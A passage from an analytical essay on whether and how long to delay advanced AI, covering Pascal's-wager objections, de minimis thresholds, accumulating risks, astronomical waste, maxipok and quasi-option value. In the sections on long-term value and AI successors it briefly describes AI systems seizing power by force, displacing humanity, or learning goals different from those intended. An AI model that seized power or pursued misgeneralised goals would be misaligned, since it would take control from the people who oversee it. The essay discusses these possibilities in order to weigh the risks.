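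In 2015 Munthe compared strong advocacy about existential risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should practice religion because even a small chance of escaping eternal torment outweighs any earthly inconvenience. By the same logic, anyone who wants to insure without limit against the end of humanity should attend mass. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in a 2016 book, and Munthe's article is a response to that reply.

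Häggström began with the familiar objection that Pascal's wager does not favour any religion, because religions contradict one another about how to escape damnation. Munthe answers that existential risk does not favour any particular precaution either, because people can imagine endless ways for humanity to end. This parallel does not always hold. Joining one church may damn you according to another, whereas stockpiling vaccines does not make an asteroid strike more likely. Delaying AI is a harder case, because it may leave humanity exposed to a disaster that a safe AI would have prevented.

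Häggström also argued that the evidence for religious doctrines is much poorer than the evidence for existential risks. Munthe replies that this assumes a minimum standard of evidence, and that any such standard looks arbitrary. A minimum standard also fits badly with the main reason for worrying about existential risks, which is that such a large harm deserves attention even when it is very uncertain. Munthe sees no way to set the standard except by asking how much time and money a possibility deserves, which was the original question.

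Häggström has the stronger argument for AI at present. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that worries about Pascal's wager are unlikely to apply to a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred, and the median researcher in the survey that Kauk reanalysed put the risk from AI at 5%. But the worry could return late in a pause. If research had cut the risk to one in ten million, someone would still have to decide whether that was low enough.

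Häggström's remaining reply was that he and others want only a moderate amount of investigation. Munthe is not sure this describes everyone, since Bostrom has called for existential risk to be a global priority. His more important point, which seems right, is that if the harm is as overwhelming as these writers believe, they owe an explanation of why a moderate amount is enough.

### Munthe's two ways out

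One way to stop is to find an option that is "good enough". Munthe imagines ten options for a technology, from O0, using it immediately, to O9, never using it. Each option in between involves spending more time and resources than the last on studying the technology before deciding. For advanced AI, O1 might be a year of testing, O5 ten years of research and O8 a century of it.

Suppose O5 is good enough, given everything at stake, including the value of making a well-founded decision. Stopping earlier is then irresponsible, because society could have gained a decent level of knowledge and did not bother. Going on to O6 or beyond demands a greater sacrifice than precaution can easily justify. At O5, society decides with what it knows, aware that further study would have taught it more, and it may still decide not to launch.

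Munthe admits that the theory has not settled what makes an option good enough. One idea is to set the standard as a compromise between the available extremes, but this gives strange results. If people already live for 300 years and a risky technology might extend that to 400 or 500, every option is more than good enough, and hardly any added risk is worth taking. If the choice is between lifespans of 30, 40 and 50 years, none of the options is good enough. If one possible outcome is an ultimate harm, any compromise shifts towards spending everything.

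Munthe therefore prefers an absolute standard, a fixed point beyond which further precaution becomes drastically harder to justify. For example, nobody should close public services or give up on clean drinking water to fund an escape to other stars in case a meteorite strikes. Few people would disagree, but the example is so extreme that it hardly helps to show where the fixed point lies.

The idea helps explain why people disagree about delaying AI. Munthe notes that testing a new treatment justifies less sacrifice when patients have no other therapy than when they have a decent one. Someone who thinks life today is already good will give up a lot to avoid risking it, but Bostrom's heart patient will not. World life expectancy is a little over 70, which puts us between Munthe's two imaginary cases, and people can reasonably disagree about which is closer.

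Munthe's other solution is to set end points and exit conditions before starting to study existential risks. These can be somewhat arbitrary, because they only have to work reasonably well. Munthe bases this proposal on how people behave. For example, a rule that demands very complicated passwords makes people write them down, so a slightly weaker rule may give better security. Munthe thinks that people are similarly reluctant to start a large and vague project but, once they have started, keep finding reasons to extend it. An open-ended commitment to studying existential risks would then either never begin or never end.

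Munthe finds this pragmatic route slightly more promising, since it does not depend on an unfinished theory. The psychology is plausible, although Munthe relies on readers to recognise it from their own experience. A bigger problem is that a limit may persuade people to start taking precautions without giving them a good reason to stop. Suppose a government announces a ten-year pause, and the risk of launching is still 8% when it ends. The promise to end the pause after ten years is a poor reason to launch. A conditional moratorium avoids this problem because it ends only once specified results are achieved, but it could continue indefinitely if they never are.

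### When several catastrophes threaten

Resources that society uses to avert one catastrophe are not available to avert others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that it can therefore be wrong to avert them all, even if averting each one on its own passes a cost-benefit test.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike later unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, meaning everything people buy and use. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer.

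| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society should be willing to pay up to 40% of consumption to remove either of the two threats, so each, considered alone, looks worth removing at a cost of 35%. But once society has removed one, removing the other is worth only a third of what remains, which is less than the 35% it would cost. The best policy is to avert exactly one, and it doesn't matter which.

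In an example with three catastrophes, the best policy is to avert the second and third and leave the first, even though averting the first brings by far the largest benefit and would be the right choice if society could avert only one. Small threats can add up too. Suppose society faces many independent catastrophes, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify averting all of them, but in Martin and Pindyck's model it is best to avert only 17. If losses hurt poorer people more steeply than in the table, the number falls to 9 or even 6.

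This partly answers the black hole challenge, because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful. It also matters for a long pause in AI, which might leave people poorer and so less willing to pay for protection against pandemics or nuclear war. But the effect does little to limit what society should pay to avert the worst threats. If each catastrophe in the table destroyed 99% of consumption instead of half, society should pay up to about 99% to avert just one of them. It should still give up almost everything to avert a near-extinction disaster that was certain to happen.

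### Can some risks be too small to count?

A simpler way to limit precaution is to ignore any risk below a certain size, a rule philosophers call the *de minimis* principle. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that no such threshold belongs in a theory of rational choice.

Some proposals try to base the threshold on a fact about the world. One would ignore man-made risks no greater than natural ones of the same type, but natural risks such as radon gas can be serious. Another would ignore risks whose effects nobody could detect. Yet a substance that raises the chance of death from almost nothing to 0.5% leaves identifiable victims, while the same increase from 10% to 10.5% may be hidden by ordinary variation. A plain number such as one in a million is no better, since there is no obvious reason to ignore that risk but not one of 1.00001 in a million.

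Peterson accepts that the boundary is vague, but thinks some risks clearly fall below it, such as one in a trillion over a lifetime. Vagueness alone is not a serious problem, since plenty of useful words are vague. The number of people at risk matters more. If each person in a village of 100 faces a one in 10,000 risk of death, probably nobody will die, but in an imaginary population of 10²⁰, a one in a trillion risk to each person would mean about 100 million deaths.

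The threshold therefore has to depend on context, and this leads to Lundgren and Stefánsson's main objection. Suppose a thousand towns of 10,000 people each use a chemical that gives every resident a one in a million chance of dying. Each town expects 0.01 deaths and might reasonably ignore the risk, but the country expects ten. If the towns decide separately, applying the principle means ignoring ten expected deaths. If national regulators decide, they must consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, along with the other chemicals they may approve later, which is work the threshold was supposed to spare them.

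The de minimis principle ignores small risks completely, so it also gives an odd result when two options differ only in such a risk. If one of two otherwise identical playground paints slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition, the principle ranks the paints equally, although the safer paint is plainly better. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* makes the same objection to a newer version of the principle, which ignores abnormal possibilities rather than improbable ones.

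These objections are weaker against *de minimis* as a working habit, which is roughly how Aven and Seif defended it. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond to that defence in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* They had already argued in their earlier article that adjusting the threshold to how much people know would not help, because the same problems arise at every level of knowledge where a threshold applies.

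A threshold need not be arbitrary if it comes from the stakes. One example is the break-even risk of about 2.4% for a catastrophe valued at −4,000. But that figure marks where a risk becomes worth taking, not where it becomes too small to count. The conflict between towns and country does not arise with extinction, because everyone would die together. A similar conflict does arise over time, between judging one decision and judging a long series.

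### Fifty small steps

Suppose developers reach advanced AI in 50 steps, each with an independent 0.2% chance of catastrophe. A precautionary principle that forbids any step with a risk above 1% permits every one of them. Yet the chance of catastrophe across all 50 is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%.

Repeated risks build up, as Taleb's ruin argument showed, but a precautionary principle may not account for this because it does not specify whether to judge a single step or the whole series. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, takes this problem from the philosopher Johanna Thoma's "Time for Caution" and applies it to AI. A slightly more advanced system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, for instance in medicine, so the principle is likely to favour each step when applied to it alone, even though the steps together warrant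 caution.

Keeping a running total does not fully solve this. In the example, the total passes the 1% threshold at the sixth step, but in practice the threshold is probably vague, as Thoma argues, so no single step seems to cross it.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* describes the same problem with chemicals. A regulator who approves chemicals one at a time may end up with a set that the principle forbids, even if the chemicals do not interact. To rule this out, the regulator would have to consider together every chemical that anyone will ever submit. Comparing each option only with the previous one does not solve the problem either. If a rise of 0.2 percentage points is small enough to accept in return for better products, each step is acceptable once developers have taken the one before it. But someone who accepts every step may still refuse to go straight from the first to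 the fiftieth.

Some dangers do not divide neatly into steps. Vredenburgh uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which build up as connected systems lose their resilience. Banks, for example, spent decades reducing their cash reserves, and for a long time this caused no crisis because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. If AI spreads through the economy, politics and the military in a similar way, each new use may look harmless until one shock brings several systems down.

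#### Possible remedies

The obvious remedy is to judge the whole series. This gets the total risk right, but it is crude, because forbidding all 50 steps would also lose the benefits of the first five, which together carry a risk of just under 1%. Someone must also decide whether the series covers one company's systems, one country's or everyone's. Vredenburgh is pessimistic about politicians choosing a scope that leads to a ban, given their short-term thinking about climate change.

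A risk budget is more precise. Society might allow a total risk of 1%, which would let developers take five steps at 0.2% each. But once humanity has survived those five, the sixth step carries the same risk as the first and may bring greater benefits, so it seems odd to forbid it. A regulator who reasons this way every time will allow all 50 steps. The budget works only if regulators keep counting risks that have already passed. That makes sense as a policy for the whole series, but it is hard to defend when regulators are deciding only on the next step.

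Another remedy is to drop the threshold and weigh each step's risk, however small, against its benefits. If a catastrophe counts as −4,000, a 0.2% chance of one counts as −8, and a step with that risk should go ahead only if its benefits are worth more than 8. Judging the steps singly or together then makes much less difference. But this is simply expected-value reasoning, which needs the probabilities that many precautionary principles try to do without. These probabilities are especially hard to estimate for accumulative risks, where the danger of one more step depends on how fragile everything else has become.

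For accumulative risks, Vredenburgh recommends testing the resilience of the whole system. Central banks already run stress tests, which estimate whether banks could withstand a sudden shock. Researchers have not yet developed good equivalents for a society that depends on AI.

If nobody sets a limit in advance, an accident might lead to one. Vredenburgh responds to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think an accident is a more promising route to a ban on powerful AI than careful reflection. Vredenburgh agrees for decisive risks, but doubts that anyone could rely on accidents in a way that is both effective and morally permissible. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would use the victims as a mere means. Without such a plan, survival depends largely on luck, because the accident has to be bad enough to bring about a ban but not bad enough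 to end humanity. With accumulative risks, there may be no useful warning, since a weakening system can keep absorbing shocks until it is close to collapse.

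## Why the value of the long future favours long delays

Extinction seems bad enough to raise the black hole challenge mainly because it would prevent the lives of all the people who might come later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many such people there could be and concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although the estimate seems at first to favour building advanced technology as fast as possible.

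### What a second of delay costs

Stars are burning energy that nobody uses. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If a lifetime lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

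That is Bostrom's cautious estimate. His larger one assumes that computers could run human minds. A computer powered by a whole star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster's roughly 10¹³ stars could run 10³⁸ minds at once. Each second of delay would then mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Someone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry. Bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

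But humanity might never settle space. Delaying settlement by a second loses a huge number of lives but a minute share of the total, whereas extinction loses all of them. The estimates of lives per star therefore hardly affect the comparison. If they are a thousand times too high, both losses are a thousand times smaller and the ratio between them is unchanged.

### Where the ten million years come from

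Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. His paper doesn't show the calculation, but the reason it gives is that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.

A simple model gives the same result. Suppose the future ends at a fixed date *T* years from now, every year after a successful launch is equally good, and the years before it count for nothing. If the chance of a successful launch today is *p*, launching now is worth *pT*. Waiting *D* years raises that chance by Δ but leaves only *T* − *D* good years, so it is worth (*p* + Δ)(*T* − *D*). The two are equal when

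*D* = Δ*T* / (*p* + Δ).

If the future lasts a billion years, the chance of success is 90% and the delay raises it by one percentage point, then *D* = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 / 0.91, or about 11 million years. For a future of five billion years, *D* is about 55 million years.

*Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the loss from delay using the age of the universe. The universe is about ten billion years old, so its usable resources are probably not decaying by more than about one part in ten billion a year. At that rate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 100 million years. A ten-year delay would lose about a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1% existential risk would lose a thousandth in expectation, or a million times as much.

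The best delay may still be far shorter than ten million years. Suppose again that launching today carries a 10% risk and each year of research removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. In a billion-year future, the best time to launch is after 153 years, when the risk has fallen to about one in a hundred million. After that, the risk removed by another year of research is worth less than the year lost to waiting. A permanent ban would do badly on this measure, because never using the technology could waste most of humanity's potential, which is itself a form of existential catastrophe.

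### Expected value without precaution

If success would bring a billion years of benefits, a ten-year delay that lowers the launch risk from 10% to 8% is worthwhile. The delay loses only a hundred-millionth of the benefits, so waiting is worth almost 920 million expected years, compared with 900 million for launching now. The same delay looked like a bad choice earlier because there were only fifty years of benefits, and ten years was a fifth of them.

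So a risk-neutral person should accept the delay. The argument doesn't require giving extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak does, or putting the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread statement does. It also doesn't require treating extinction as worse than nothing, since the calculation values it at zero.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a standard (or total) utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it. He had introduced a rule of thumb called maxipok in 2002, and restated it in a 2013 paper, which *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) quotes. The rule tells people acting for the good of humanity as a whole to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

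In practice, maxipok often recommends the same thing as lexical precaution, but for a different reason. Bostrom gives catastrophe no special status and thinks it outweighs other considerations only because so much is at stake. Anyone who thinks less is at stake can therefore reject maxipok while still accepting expected value reasoning.

### If later lives count for less

Bostrom assumes that a good life counts equally whether it happens now or in a million years. With a yearly discount rate *r*, waiting *D* years divides the value of success by (1 + *r*)ᴰ, so the longest delay worth accepting is

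*D* = ln((*p* + Δ)/*p*) / ln(1 + *r*).

With a discount rate of 1% a year, the same 90% chance of success and the same gain of one percentage point, the acceptable delay falls from eleven million years to ln(0.91/0.90)/ln(1.01), or about 1.1 years.

| Yearly discount rate | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 0% (billion-year future) | 11 million years |
| 0.0001% | 11,000 years |
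| 0.01% | 110 years |
| 0.1% | 11 years |
| 1% | 1.1 years |
| 3% | 4.5 months |

The ten-year delay that removes two percentage points of risk is not worthwhile at any annual discount rate above about 0.22%. Bostrom wrote that the conclusion would hold with some discounting, but he was discussing whether unused stars are a great loss. The case for very long delays holds only if the discount rate is close to zero.

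There are good reasons to reject even a 1% annual discount rate if it stands for pure impatience. At that rate, one death today counts for as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord uses the phrase "robbing tomorrow to pay for today" to describe a case for faster progress that depends on this kind of impatience.

Some opponents of an AI pause defend a small discount rate as an allowance for how little we know about the distant future. That uncertainty is a good reason to avoid overconfidence, but a discount rate is the wrong way to account for it. Doubt about whether a pause will work should lower Δ, and doubt about whether anyone will be alive later should shorten the expected future. Neither doubt is a reason to care less about the people who do live later.

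### If the future is short

A constant risk of extinction affects the calculation exactly as a discount rate does. If humanity always faces a 0.1% yearly risk, even after a successful launch, it can expect to last only another thousand years, and one percentage point is worth about eleven years of delay. The ten-million-year figure therefore requires the yearly risk to fall to around one in a billion and stay there.

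This is a lot to assume, and it fits awkwardly with the belief that humanity is now in great danger. Anyone who holds both views must think the danger is temporary. It may be, since a safe superintelligence might prevent most disasters and people spread over many star systems would be hard to wipe out all at once, but these are guesses.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that the argument only requires a long future to be possible. Suppose the future has a 99% chance of ending within a thousand years whatever anyone does, and a 1% chance of lasting a billion. The acceptable delay is still almost eleven million years, because the billion-year case contributes nearly all the expected value of both options. The arithmetic is correct, but the decision then depends almost entirely on an unlikely scenario, and people who distrust Pascal's wager will probably distrust this argument too.

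The calculation also assumed that humanity's end has a fixed date, such as the death of the Sun. Ord points out that the end may depend on how far civilisation has developed, for example if some future invention leads inevitably to extinction. Advancing all progress by a year would then also bring the end forward by a year. Humanity would reach the better years sooner but get no more of them, and would lose a year at today's quality of life.

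Slowing all progress would have the opposite effect and add a year, so a delay might lose nothing. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he is explicit that this is not an argument against progress. An AI pause would also hold back only one technology, so it could change the order of inventions as well as their dates. Still, the case for waiting holds even with a fixed end date, which is the assumption less favourable to delay.

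### If the delay does not make us safer

Bostrom's argument supports a delay only if the delay raises the chance of survival. In a billion-year future, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers total risk by only about one in a hundred million. But if it raises total risk by that much, because other disasters strike during the wait or less careful developers take the lead, the value of the long future favours launching at once.

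This makes the conclusion very sensitive to effects far too small for anyone to measure. That sensitivity hardly matters if a pause is likely to remove several percentage points of risk. But if supporters of a particular pause can say only that it might help slightly, they also need a reason to think it won't slightly hurt. The size of the future is not such a reason, because it magnifies harm and benefit alike.

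### If only present people count

Extinction would destroy nearly all value only if people who don't yet exist count morally. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that, on a person-affecting view, the loss from sudden extinction would be about forty years of life, on average, for each of the six billion people then alive. That loss would be terrible, but comparable to the harm done by poverty and disease, so it would not outweigh all other concerns.

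Bostrom then added that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settling space, perhaps because researchers learn to stop ageing. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years could be worth a great deal to them. This would give them a stronger reason to avoid extinction, but also a reason to hurry, since they have to survive until the treatment arrives. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence starts from this conflict.

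### Futures that are neither best nor worthless

Someone can also accept that the long future matters most without accepting that its value depends almost entirely on survival. In 2013 Beckstead argued that Bostrom had shown the importance of humanity's long-term potential, but not that reducing existential risk is the best way to increase that potential. Smaller changes in how civilisation develops might do as much good.

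*Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) develops this into a case against maxipok. They imagine that terrorists could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95, yet maxipok recommends accepting it.

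They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

- its existential impact, which is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value the surviving future would have had anyway;
- its trajectory impact, which is the new chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the change in the value of the surviving future.

For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−5) = −5, for a total of −4. Under maxipok, only the existential impact of 1 counts.

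Ignoring trajectory impact would be harmless if nearly all futures were either near-best or near-worthless and nothing we did could move a future into the range between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom has suggested in its support that any sufficiently good civilisation may gradually develop into the best one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments.

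Another possible reason is that value has a fairly low ceiling. A peaceful world of a hundred billion very happy people may seem about as good as a future could be, in which case most surviving civilisations might come close to the maximum. But even if there is a limit to how much value happiness can add, there does not seem to be a similar limit to how bad suffering can get, since a hell ten times larger seems far worse. Bad futures could therefore still differ enormously in value.

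The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so a civilisation that misses it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they point out that different groups may divide up space, with only some pursuing the best use. The future could then have any value between almost nothing and the maximum, depending on how much space each group gets.

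Improvements short of preventing catastrophe also have to last, or they will make little difference over a billion years. MacAskill and Assadi think such improvements could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. Groups that settle star systems might also be able to defend them forever. MacAskill and Assadi consider permanent "lock-in" of this kind at least as likely this century as extinction. Its likelihood is hard to judge because nobody has observed a political system lasting even a few thousand years unchanged. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, their shorter version of the argument, doubted that even an AGI's values would stay fixed while it kept learning about the world.

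#### What this means for a pause

MacAskill and Assadi list delaying AGI among the ways to improve the future, because people would have more time to deliberate before making permanent choices. Suppose a pause leaves the risk of extinction at 10% but makes the future 1% better if we survive. The pause has no value under Maxipok, but its trajectory impact is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as lowering extinction risk by 0.9 percentage points. In a billion-year future, that would justify almost ten million years of delay.

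A pause can also make the future worse. The ten-year delay that lowers risk from 10% to 8% does more harm than good if the institutions that enforce it permanently reduce the value of the future by more than about 2.2%. The lost ten years hardly matter, so supporters of a long pause have more reason to worry about what sort of power would enforce it than about how long it would last.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* defended Bostrom by noting that he had offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which a few counterexamples can't refute. Critics would have to show that some other rule gives better advice more often. MacAskill and Assadi suggest avoiding harmful lock-in and improving any that does occur, which is sensible but much harder to apply when people disagree about what is harmful.

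The same commenter preferred a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lasting mistakes would destroy over 90% of the future's value and so already count as existential catastrophes. Cases like the world government would then be rare. That may be true, but it is as speculative as the opposite view.

Another commenter made the more practical point that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent. Even someone who rejects maxipok as an ethical principle might therefore want to argue for an international pause on the grounds of survival.

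### AI successors

The comparison between delay and extinction also depends on the assumption that almost nothing of value will follow if humanity dies out. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that this may be false if AI causes the extinction. A large enough asteroid would leave nobody to build a civilisation, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might build one themselves, and their lives might be valuable too.

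A total utilitarian has no reason to prefer human well-being to equal well-being in a machine. Barnett therefore thinks the usual case for delaying AI relies on a preference for the human species that utilitarianism does not support. In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett compared three moral perspectives and found that only one, which was not total utilitarianism, clearly favoured a significant delay for the sake of alignment.

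Barnett accepts that human extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. Barnett also allows that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay, for instance by arguing that AI systems will not be conscious or that a takeover would cause immense suffering, but objects that people who use the astronomical waste argument rarely make that case.

Suppose that a future run by AI successors would be worth a fraction *s* of one in which the launch goes well for humans. Lowering the risk of takeover from 10% to 8% then gains 0.02 × (1 − *s*) of the value of the future. If *s* is 0.999 and the future lasts a billion years, the gain is still worth 20,000 years, far more than the ten years lost to a ten-year delay. Showing that AI lives would have great value is therefore not enough to defeat the argument for delay.

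But if *s* is 1.01, the same delay loses the equivalent of 200,000 years. The utilitarian case depends on whether *s* is above or below 1 on average, and Barnett thinks we have too little evidence to say which. AI systems might as easily have better values than ours as worse ones. Barnett also thinks it would be foolish to commit to a pause on odds that seem to be 51 to 49 in its favour, although a strict maximiser of expected value would do so.

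Many people who replied to Barnett disputed this even-handedness. One commenter said that equal value is a strong claim that needs evidence, and that calling the alternative speciesist does not provide any. Others thought that AI systems would probably not care about what we care about, whereas our descendants will share much of our biology and culture. Barnett answered that every generation of humans is replaced by another with somewhat different values, and that human data and training methods will shape AI systems too. This answer is somewhat persuasive, but a shared source of data is weak evidence of shared values, as the agent that learned to go to the coin's old location showed on a small scale.

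A further difficulty is that AI successors might feel nothing, in which case most utilitarians would say that their civilisation had no value, however advanced it was. Barnett replies that several mainstream theories make conscious AI likely, because they tie consciousness to what a system computes rather than what it is made of. Even if the successors were conscious, their lives would also have to go well. A commenter on the earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suggested that what kind of beings come to exist may matter much more than how many.

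Some replies abandon total utilitarianism. One commenter argued that existing people strongly want humanity to continue, while AI systems that are never created have no wishes to frustrate. Barnett responded that if the wishes of existing people are what matter, their wish for longer and healthier lives matters too, and a delay may frustrate it. Appealing to the wishes of existing people moves the dispute from the long future to the interests of people now alive, where the loss from a delay is no longer a hundred-millionth of the total.

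Supporters of delay can best reply by accepting that nobody knows what AI successors would be like. An AI that seizes power by force is probably unrepresentative of the minds people might create after careful thought, so even someone who would welcome machine successors has a reason to choose them deliberately. If researchers can learn more about what AI systems value and whether they feel anything, humanity has a reason to wait, because it can still hand over the future later but could not take it back from successors that had replaced it.

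## Option value: what waiting is worth when more will be known later

Someone who expects a short future and has no special fear of catastrophe can still have a good reason to wait, if waiting will bring useful information before an irreversible step. Economists worked this out in two papers on land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower an activity's net benefits and so justify restricting it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

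### The two-period model

A planner has to decide whether to clear or preserve a piece of wild land in each of two periods. Land cleared in the first period stays cleared, but preserved land can still be cleared in the second. The planner doesn't yet know how valuable the wild land is, perhaps because nobody has studied its plants, but will find out before the second period.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a book on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a planner who preserves a forest now and decides later whether to clear it. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, continuing to preserve it brings a total of 320, while clearing it brings 140. If it turns out to be less valuable, continuing to preserve it brings 60, while clearing it still brings 140.

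Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely. Preserving the forest for ever is then worth (320 + 60)/2 = 190 on average. A planner who waits for the answer can keep a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one, which is worth (320 + 140)/2 = 230 on average. Clearing the forest today therefore makes sense only if it brings more than 230, but a planner who ignores the chance to learn would clear it for anything above 190.

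The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value, which is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use, it is

QOV = E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]).

*B*₀ and *B*₁ are the later benefits of preserving and of developing, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average benefit of learning the truth and then picking the better option. The second is the average benefit of picking the option that looks better on average, without learning the truth. The first can never be smaller, because people who learn the truth can still choose what they would have chosen without it.

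Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, grants that it may seem irrational to use averages in place of uncertain values and ignore future learning, but generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, did so.

### A launch with a one in five chance of catastrophe

The same model applies to a dangerous technology, with launching in place of clearing the land. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of success, worth 100, and a 20% chance of catastrophe, worth −300. Launching now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so it is better than never launching, which is worth 0.

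Suppose the society waits, which multiplies every payoff by 0.9 because everything happens later. If it learns nothing in the meantime, it will still want to launch, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, slightly less than the 20 from launching at once. If it learns for certain whether the technology is dangerous, it can launch a safe technology and scrap a dangerous one. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72, and the quasi-option value is 72 − 18 = 54.

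All of that 54 comes from avoiding a mistake. Without learning, the society has a 20% chance of launching a dangerous technology and losing 270, and 0.2 × 270 = 54. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, compares this kind of quantity to a "shadow tax" on development. A society that ignored the prospect of learning would still make the right choice if it were charged 54 for launching now, because launching now would be worth −34 and waiting 18.

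Certainty is a lot to expect from research. If the chance of learning the truth during the wait is *q*, waiting is worth

72*q* + 18(1 − *q*) = 18 + 54*q*,

which is more than 20 once *q* exceeds 2/54, or about 3.7%. A one in twenty-five chance of a decisive answer is therefore enough to justify the wait.

The required chance is so low because this delay costs very little. It rises quickly as the delay becomes more expensive.

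| Share of the stakes that delay destroys | Chance of learning the truth at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 100% |

If the society is sure to learn the truth, waiting is better as long as the delay destroys less than 75% of the stakes.

Whether delay should shrink the catastrophe as well as the benefits is debatable, since extinction in ten years may be almost as bad as extinction today. If only the benefits shrink, waiting without learning is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12. Waiting with certain learning is still worth 72, because the society never launches the technology if it is dangerous. The chance of learning then has to exceed about 13% for waiting to be better than launching now. That is well above the 3.7% required when both shrink, but still modest.

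In this example, a worse catastrophe makes learning more valuable only until the value of learning reaches 72. If the catastrophe counts as −3,000, a society that expects to learn nothing will never launch, which is worth 0. Learning the truth raises this to 72, and it would do the same if the catastrophe counted as −3 million. The society could already avoid the catastrophe by never launching, so learning adds only the chance to launch safely. People who think extinction is overwhelmingly bad therefore have a reason to keep studying the technology instead of banning it for good. The OECD chapter similarly concludes that waiting is better than committing to preserve a forest permanently whenever the forest might turn out to be worth less than the farmland.

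### Why this is not risk aversion

Every figure in the example is a plain expected value. Even without a precautionary principle, a risk-neutral person, who is indifferent between 100 for certain and a coin toss for 200 or nothing, should prefer waiting, which is worth 72, to launching, which is worth 20.

A society that follows maximin may also wait, but it acts differently from a risk-neutral one if the research fails. Suppose the research had a 50% chance of showing whether the technology is safe, and it ends without an answer. The risk-neutral society then launches, because a launch is still worth 18 and scrapping the technology is worth 0. The maximin society doesn't launch, because a launch might end in catastrophe. Before the wait begins, a plan to launch unless the news is bad is worth 45, compared with 36 for a plan to launch only after proof of safety.

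A risk-neutral society will also launch at once if the danger is small enough. With a 3% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, launching now is worth 88 and waiting for a certain answer is worth 87.3. The quasi-option value is still positive, at 8.1, because a society that waits is better off learning than not learning. But the delay loses slightly more value than the information adds. A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't by itself show that waiting is best, as the EA Forum's *Option value* page also notes.

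Unlike Gardiner's core principle, this method needs probabilities. The OECD chapter argues that it stays relevant even when nobody can estimate them, because waiting may lead to better estimates. That is a fair reason to think waiting has some value, but without probabilities nobody can say whether that value exceeds the cost of delay.

### Other values with similar names

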